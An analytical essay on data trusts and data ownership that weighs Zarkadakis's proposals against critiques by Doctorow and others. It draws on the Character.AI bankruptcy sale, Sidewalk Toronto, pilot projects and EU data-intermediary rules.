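Some critics think a higher price would only make matters worse. In *Unpermissioned research*, a 2026 post on Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow argues that privacy is a human right, and that people cannot sell human rights, just as they cannot sell themselves into slavery. If privacy were property, he says, Facebook's surveillance would be fine, because users "traded" their privacy for a way to talk to their friends.

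Doctorow also points out that many people can hold the same information. Who your mother is, for example, is information about you, her, your siblings and your grandparents. You can refuse to sell your family tree, but a cousin may sell it anyway. Mutual ownership partly solves this problem, since a family in one trust could make one decision. However, a trust run by a city or a trade union would seldom include whole families, and it could do nothing about copies that companies already have.

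Delacroix and Lawrence have a related reason for calling ownership "unlikely". Following the legal scholar Barbara Evans, they compare any realistic right to own data to the rights of people whose land borders a river. These people may use the water, but so may their neighbours upstream and downstream, and the public interest can override them all. People who want to own their data tend to imagine something more like a house they can lock. The river model fits mutual ownership fairly well, and Zarkadakis, who admires Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, might accept it. But it would hurt the finances of his proposal, because owners can't charge much for data that others are free to use.

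They call ownership "inadequate" because of the kind of harm that data can do. No single disclosure matters much, but together they let strangers build a detailed picture of a person and keep judging her by it. Few people have the time or knowledge to monitor every disclosure, and money does not undo the harm. Trustees could do the monitoring for their members. Joint ownership does not make the harm easier to compensate, and it adds the risk that a majority will vote to sell data that a minority wants to keep private.

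Delacroix and Lawrence trace much of the disagreement to what each side worries about. People who worry about the distribution of wealth tend to say "it's our data", while those who worry about manipulation turn to human rights. Zarkadakis worries mostly about wealth, and his answer deals less well with manipulation.

Doctorow's point about poverty is the most serious objection to a scheme that promises an income. A person struggling to pay the rent may not be able to turn down a few dollars a year, as a rich person can. Companies can then use her data to charge her more and work out the lowest wage she would accept, which leaves her poorer and more willing to sell more data.

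A few dollars a year would not put much pressure on most people, so the objection is weak at realistic prices. It would be strong if Zarkadakis were right about the money, because hardly anyone on a low income could turn down $2,000 a month. A mutually owned trust can remove this pressure by paying every resident the same amount, including those who share nothing. A true UBI requires this, but the trust would then have to find another way to persuade people to share. Poor cities might also agree to terms that rich cities would reject.

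Individual ownership has another weakness, which Doctorow describes in the case of copyright. If writers gained a right to control AI training, media companies would require them to sign it away in the standard contract. An app could likewise require users to give up a right to their personal data by ticking a box before they can open an account. Doctorow contrasts this with the Hollywood writers, who won control over the use of AI in their work through their union. Mutual ownership deals with this problem well, as long as the law stops members from signing away the common right. Zarkadakis's suggestion that unions run data trusts is close to what Doctorow admires, though the union's strength would come more from collective bargaining than from ownership.

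### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its users had told its characters, some of which presented themselves as therapists or doctors, about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company had stated in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The US Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies found the policy "ambiguous" and thought it might allow the sale of at least some chats. The office also quoted a chatbot's assurance that it would share nothing "unless you give the okay" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

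In mid-November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed a day earlier, as the opening bidder for its auction, with an offer of $10 million. Rijo (2026) examined the signed contract in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract required a court order transferring the chats without further consent. Character.AI's promises in it about users' privacy expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about what it would do afterwards.

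Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected to the sale. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), they complained that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy, that users could not delete their data before the transfer, and that nothing would stop the buyer from reselling it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) quotes North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court had already ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale.

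Smirks and Pangs won the auction with its higher bid. Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer and says the data move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The court was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. The company's explanation is reasonable for people who want to keep using the app, but it does not help those who want their conversations deleted.

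An individual property right in data might have changed little. Many online services already let users keep the copyright in what they write, but take a broad licence to use it. If users had owned their chats, Character.AI would probably have asked for a licence it could pass on to a buyer, and most users would have agreed without reading it.

A trust would have made more difference if it had existed before the bankruptcy. Creditors generally cannot take property that a company holds on trust for others, just as a solicitor's creditors cannot take clients' money. An independent trust could also have given Character.AI access to the data on the condition that, if the company failed or was sold, its access would end and it would delete its copies. Neither protection requires users to own their data, because trustees can hold contractual rights instead. But the trust would have needed enough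 members to make Character.AI accept these terms, and people do not usually join an association before they start sharing personal matters with a chatbot.

The models are harder to protect than the chats. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the company may have built its models with data it had no right to collect, and wants the court to find out how it built them before anyone buys them. Trustees could have taken back the chats but could not easily have removed what the models had already learned from them.

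TechSpot notes that bankruptcy law will treat such archives as property unless courts or regulators decide otherwise. Zarkadakis could argue that the company can sell the chats because users have no competing property right, while Doctorow could argue that the mistake was to treat the chats as something to sell. Public officials intervened using consumer protection and privacy law. This favours Doctorow's view, though they stepped in only after the company had failed, and a trust could have set its conditions years earlier.

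The case also counts against Zarkadakis's wish to turn datasets into financial assets. He wants new financial instruments to pay for creating data trusts and cooperatives, and his model is an airline that borrowed against its loyalty programme. A trust that borrowed against its members' data could lose control of the data to its lender if it defaulted, leaving the members in much the same position as the users of Character.AI. Legislators who adopted his property right could prevent this by forbidding trusts to use personal data as collateral, but that would also remove one of the ways he hopes to fund trusts.

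## Citizen control of data, in theory and in practice

Zarkadakis wants citizens to run data trusts as well as collect money from them. In his Atlantic Council essay, he suggests that data providers could elect the trustees, audit their performance, and vote on the trust's constitution and policies. The fiduciary duty already lets members sue a trustee who betrays them, but it is less help against an honest one who makes poor decisions, whom members could vote out.

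Of the founders Zarkadakis has in mind, unions and professional associations would find it easiest to start a data trust, because they know who their members are and already hold elections. A city would find it harder because its sensors record commuters and tourists who can't vote there, and its government may want the data for its own purposes, such as policing.

### Elected trustees and fixed terms

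Elections are hard to reconcile with trust law. In December 2018 the Canadian company Element AI and the British foundation Nesta held a workshop on data trusts, which they described in a white paper, *Data trusts*. Participants asked what would happen if a city government acted as trustee and voters then elected a new one with different plans. In a traditional trust, very little would change, because the founders set the terms and the trustees must follow them. According to the white paper, an organisation that can keep changing its terms is closer to a corporation. Members of Zarkadakis's data trust would vote on its constitution, so by this test it would be closer to a corporation than to a trust.

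The test seems too strict. Many British workplace pension schemes are trusts, and their founding documents usually allow the rules to be changed. By law, members must be able to nominate at least a third of the trustees, and changes generally cannot take away pensions that members have already earned. In a data trust, a majority could similarly change the policy for future projects but could not loosen the conditions on which a member had already shared her records.

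Britain's trust ports are another precedent. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, a 2021 report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, describes how port users, local residents and government agencies sit together on the ports' boards. Board members make decisions democratically but still owe a duty of loyalty and care. Similarly, a data trustee elected on a promise of higher dividends would owe the same duty to the members who voted against her as to those who voted for her.

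A trust also needs enough members for companies to take it seriously. The workshop participants suggested that governments could help where they already issue licences. A city could require ride-hailing companies to negotiate access to data with an independent trust as a condition of their licence. This would suit Zarkadakis's idea of a trust for gig workers, which a drivers' union could run. The licence condition would also give the trust bargaining power from the start, which a voluntary association might take years to build.

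### Assemblies and shared resources

Few members would have time to supervise their trustees closely. The white paper cites an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website a person visits would take 244 hours a year. Trustees could read these policies for their members, but someone would still have to check the trustees' work.

A citizen assembly reduces the burden by giving it to a few people at a time. The organisers choose its members at random, so it roughly resembles the population. For example, a data trust could ask an assembly whether an insurer should have access to genetic data, then put the assembly's advice to all the trust's members.

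Kariotis (2020), in *Civic Data Trusts*, suggests borrowing from participatory budgeting, in which residents of cities such as Porto Alegre and Reykjavik work out spending proposals with officials and vote on them. In a data trust, residents would discuss and vote on which uses of data are reasonable, and the trustee would carry out their decisions. But Kariotis points out that many of Brazil's schemes grew out of decades of political struggle, and doubts that other places can simply copy them. Participation can also be token, when an organisation has already decided what to do and consults people to make the decision look legitimate.

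Zarkadakis takes the rules for such a community from Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources such as fisheries. In his 2022 slides for Voxiberate, Zarkadakis summarises her advice in eight points:

- set clear boundaries;
- define rules locally;
- let members take part in making decisions;
- hold people to account once the rules are set;
- resolve conflicts in graduated steps;
- make it easy and cheap to resolve them;
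- harmonise rules with other groups in the region;
- create further structures of governance as needed.

Most of this applies easily to data trusts. A trust could warn a company for a first minor breach, suspend its access for a second, and end the contract for a third, without going to court each time. Common rules would help a medical researcher who needs data from several trusts.

However, rules for sharing data are harder to enforce than rules for fishing. In a fishing village, the people who make the rules also fish. They can see a neighbour's boat, and they all suffer if the stock collapses. In a data trust, members supply the data and outsiders use it. A company can misuse a copy without anyone noticing, and the original records remain as useful to the company as before. A data trust would therefore need audits and technical controls to do much of what Ostrom's villagers could do by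 watching one another.

### Tradable tokens and votes

In 2020 Zarkadakis also proposed to "tokenize mutual ownership of a data trust". The trust would divide its ownership into digital tokens, record them on a blockchain, and let people trade them on regulated exchanges. He hoped these new financial assets would pay for setting up trusts.

Trading tokens could undo the mutual ownership by letting a company buy control of the trust, even a company whose access to data the trust was meant to limit. Suppose a city of one million people gives each resident one token, which carries one vote, and residents use only 10% of their tokens in a typical vote. A company that bought 91,000 tokens could then outvote the residents, who would use 90,900 of theirs. If each token cost about $200, roughly the AAdvantage valuation divided by the number of members, control of the trust would cost about $18 million.

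Two years later, Zarkadakis himself described this problem in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online organisations that run on software rules and usually give votes in proportion to tokens held. In his slides he called them "plutocracies" and pointed to a study by Fritsch and colleagues, *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*. Token holders can delegate their votes, and his chart from the study shows how many delegated tokens go to "community delegates", who receive less than half of their votes from any single address. A delegate who gets most of her votes from one address probably represents one large holder. The measure may make a DAO look more democratic than it is, because a rich holder can spread tokens over several addresses.

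He also cited web researcher Jakob Nielsen's "90-9-1" rule of thumb, which says that in a typical online community 90% of people only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% make most of the contributions. This suggests that a small minority would be in charge even if everyone had an equal vote.

The 2020 proposal could avoid this criticism by giving token holders only a right to income, while each member keeps one vote that she cannot sell. Zarkadakis did not specify this, and if a patient sold her token to an investor, the trustees would still have to serve both an investor who wanted income and a patient who wanted privacy. The law would have to make clear that the duty to the patient comes first, which would probably lower the price of the token.

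### Voxiberate

Voxiberate was Zarkadakis's attempt to bring citizen assemblies to DAOs, and he based its process on *Cyber Republic*. In the company's pitch, Voxiberate's *A platform for citizen assemblies on Web3* (2022), a cooperative of food delivery workers has to decide whether part of everyone's income should go into a common life insurance fund. It works as follows:

1. The software picks 300 members at random.
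2. They study the issue with an AI learning module that adapts to each person, and question experts.
3. They deliberate in groups. An algorithm takes the place of a central human facilitator and shows each member how the others think and feel.
4. The system combines the groups' deliberations, and the assembly votes and makes a recommendation.
5. All the members of the cooperative vote to support, amend or reject the motion.

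The process deals well with unequal participation, because the few people who talk most can no longer set the agenda alone. It does less about plutocracy, because the assembly only advises and the DAO holds the final vote. If votes there are weighted by tokens, a large holder can reject whatever the 300 randomly chosen members recommend.

Random selection also requires a list of people, but a DAO usually has a list of digital wallets, and one person can own many. Voxiberate's *Citizen Assemblies for Democracy*, a funding application, promised citizens anonymity by letting them log in with such a wallet. A trust run by a union could avoid the problem by using the union's membership records, though members would be less anonymous.

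Participants would earn a token called Vox, with extra for "good civic behaviour", and could exchange it for a museum pass or a discount on their taxes. Paying people to attend is sensible, since otherwise only those with free time would come. The extra payment is riskier because it could reward people for agreeing. The application mentions encouraging citizens "towards consensus", and in the slides Zarkadakis wrote that deliberation "must lead to consensus". A member who kept refusing to share health records with insurers might be right, and should not earn less for it. Kariotis, drawing on the political theorists Fung and Wright, requires only a solution that the group can accept, even if it does not reach consensus.

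Voxiberate had built a prototype and said it was working with the city of Miami. It asked a Cardano blockchain community fund for $50,000 to develop the product over three months, but the application is listed as "not approved". Companies House's *Company Overview for FELINE QUANTA LTD (11036807)* lists the firm that incubated Voxiberate as active, with a confirmation statement from October 2024, but this does not mean that the product survived. The pitch, slides and application discuss using assemblies in DAOs, cities and banks, but none proposes a data trust.

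Governments have since adopted the part of the idea that uses AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes vTaiwan, which maps opinions with the tool Polis, and Engaged California, whose first topic was how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Such programmes can organise thousands of comments by theme without losing minority views, and with AI they can involve tens of thousands of people. This supports Zarkadakis's belief that software could allow many more people to deliberate. But a consultation that anyone can join mostly gathers the views of people who choose to speak, so a data trust would still need random selection to learn what its quieter members want.

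### Sidewalk Toronto

Zarkadakis's main example of what citizen control could achieve is a failed project in Toronto. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a waterfront district with sensors throughout its streets and buildings. Zarkadakis writes that the company could not convince residents of its good intentions and had to leave in May 2020. He thinks a trust "run independently and democratically by citizen representatives" might have settled the dispute over privacy and saved the project, along with 44,000 promised jobs.

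Zarkadakis does not mention that Sidewalk Labs itself proposed a "civic data trust" in 2018. According to the white paper *Data trusts*, a board of trustees would have treated data from the district as a public asset. Companies that wanted to install pedestrian counters or adaptive traffic lights would have had to apply to the board and assess the effects on privacy. The board could have required them to remove personal details at the moment of collection.

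The experts at the workshop objected strongly that Sidewalk Labs had set the trust's terms by writing the privacy policy and guidelines it was to follow. Kariotis also faults the plan for concentrating on how companies collected data rather than how they used it, postponing decisions about privacy, and leaving unclear who the main beneficiary was. Critics also said that the public had little influence. Zarkadakis's version would have met several of these objections, because residents would have elected the trustees and written the rules.

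Whether a better trust would have saved the project is much less certain. Sidewalk Labs blamed its departure on the financial turmoil of COVID-19, which a better trust would not have eased. A company has reasons to prefer that explanation to admitting that residents did not want it, and the long dispute may have made the project more vulnerable to the pandemic. But Sidewalk Labs had already agreed to drop its trust in October 2019, in a deal with the public agency in charge of the waterfront, and it continued for another six months without one.

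A citizen-run trust would also have needed the power to say no. If most residents disliked the sensors, their trustees might have refused them and ended the project sooner, which the residents could have considered a success.

### The race with China

Zarkadakis also uses Toronto to support his argument that democracies need data trusts to catch up with China. Artyushina (2021), in *The future of data trusts and the global race to dominate AI*, reports that the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia also saw data stewards, organisations that manage data for others, as a way to lead in AI. British policymakers saw public distrust as the main obstacle. A Canadian bill would have let public data trusts reuse de-identified data for "socially beneficial purposes", but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved in 2021. Artyushina notes that these governments expected the stewards both to protect privacy and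 to help the national AI industry.

Trustees with a fiduciary duty cannot give the national interest the same weight as their members' interests. They may consider it only as far as it serves their members or the trust's terms allow. A government that founded trusts to compete with China might judge them by how much data they released, and appoint trustees who seldom refused. Elections would protect members against this, but the state could then not count on getting the data. Stronger citizen control therefore limits what Zarkadakis can promise in the competition with China.

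His evidence for the disadvantage is also weak. China's large share of the world's smart cities does little to show that those cities produce better AI or services, and the progress of AI in democracies since 2020 makes data trusts look less necessary in such a race.

### Trials and working examples

The British government's Office for AI and the Open Data Institute (ODI) ran three data trust pilots in 2018 and 2019, on city data in the London borough of Greenwich, food waste, and the illegal wildlife trade. In each, the ODI worked with organisations that wanted to share more of their data. It interviewed likely users, examined the law, designed a way of making decisions, and assessed whether a trust was viable. The pilots were meant to produce designs and a recommendation on whether to go further, so they could not show how members would behave in a working trust.

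Kariotis concludes from the ODI's work that communities often lack the skills to share and use data, even when data is plentiful. This is a particular problem for a trust whose members are supposed to audit the trustees.

The Data Trusts Initiative, which the University of Cambridge launched in 2021, later supported pilots with patients of general practitioners, residents of the Devon town of Brixham, and families in a Scottish birth study. Like Zarkadakis's unions and associations, these groups existed before anyone proposed a trust.

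The clearest picture of practice comes from the survey that the ODI and India's Aapti Institute carried out for GPAI between August and October 2021. It drew 45 responses, 22 from people building or running data trusts or similar projects and 23 from other experts. The researchers asked the first group which of six functions their projects had, such as pooling data, negotiating its use, and appointing expert trustees. The projects had between four and five of these functions on average, and appointing trustees was the least common.

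Seven respondents said that their projects had all six functions, but none held up as a data trust when the researchers looked closer:

- one had not given the project's name;
- two were not yet active;
- two made technology for data trusts;
- one preferred not to call itself a data trust;
- the last, Worker Info Exchange, helps gig workers obtain data about their work, but the researchers could not establish that it had trustees with a fiduciary duty. The organisation agreed that it did not yet meet the definition.

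The sample was small, and nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in Europe, so the researchers may have missed trusts elsewhere. But people who run a data trust had good reason to answer, and the researchers had contacted about 100 specialists directly. The other results also suggest a young field. Half of the projects had 1,000 members or fewer, and only a quarter reported any revenue. Some experts were impatient to see a working trust, and one respondent called the concept "somewhat of a fantasy".

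Cooperatives had got further. The researchers chose three established projects as case studies, including MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, and Driver's Seat, an American one for ride-hailing and delivery drivers. MIDATA did not appear to have independent trustees with fiduciary duties. Its members rely instead on ownership and votes, the democratic half of Zarkadakis's "data trust cooperative".

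Conditions have not improved since. Zahuranec, Singh and colleagues write in *Reimagining Data Governance in the Age of AI* that the use of generative AI kept growing in 2025 while open data initiatives and data access policies slowed down, and they speak of a "data winter". The European data-sharing projects that TNO studied that year mostly depended on temporary public money. A trust that loses its grant may close before AI companies become paying customers, even though more demand should help anyone who has good data to offer.

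### European rules for data intermediaries

The EU has gone furthest in writing rules for organisations of this kind. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers data intermediaries, which connect people or companies that hold data with those that want to use it. An intermediary must notify a national authority, run the service through a separate legal entity, and avoid using the data for its own purposes. If it helps individuals exercise their data rights, it must act in their best interest. The Act also recognises data cooperatives, which negotiate terms for their members and help them decide whether to consent to the use of their data.

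Van der Sloot and Keymolen worry that Google could start a data trust. These rules partly address that worry, because Google could do so only through a separate company that did not exploit the data itself. The Act comes close to Zarkadakis's fiduciary duty without using trust law, which many European countries lack. However, it does not require elections or create a property right in data. It also treats GDPR rights as personal rights that people cannot waive, so members could not permanently transfer them to a trustee.

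In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these rules into the Data Act and making registration voluntary. This would lower costs for small cooperatives. It would also let intermediaries avoid supervision by not registering, so members would have to check for themselves whether the organisation holding their data had accepted the rules.
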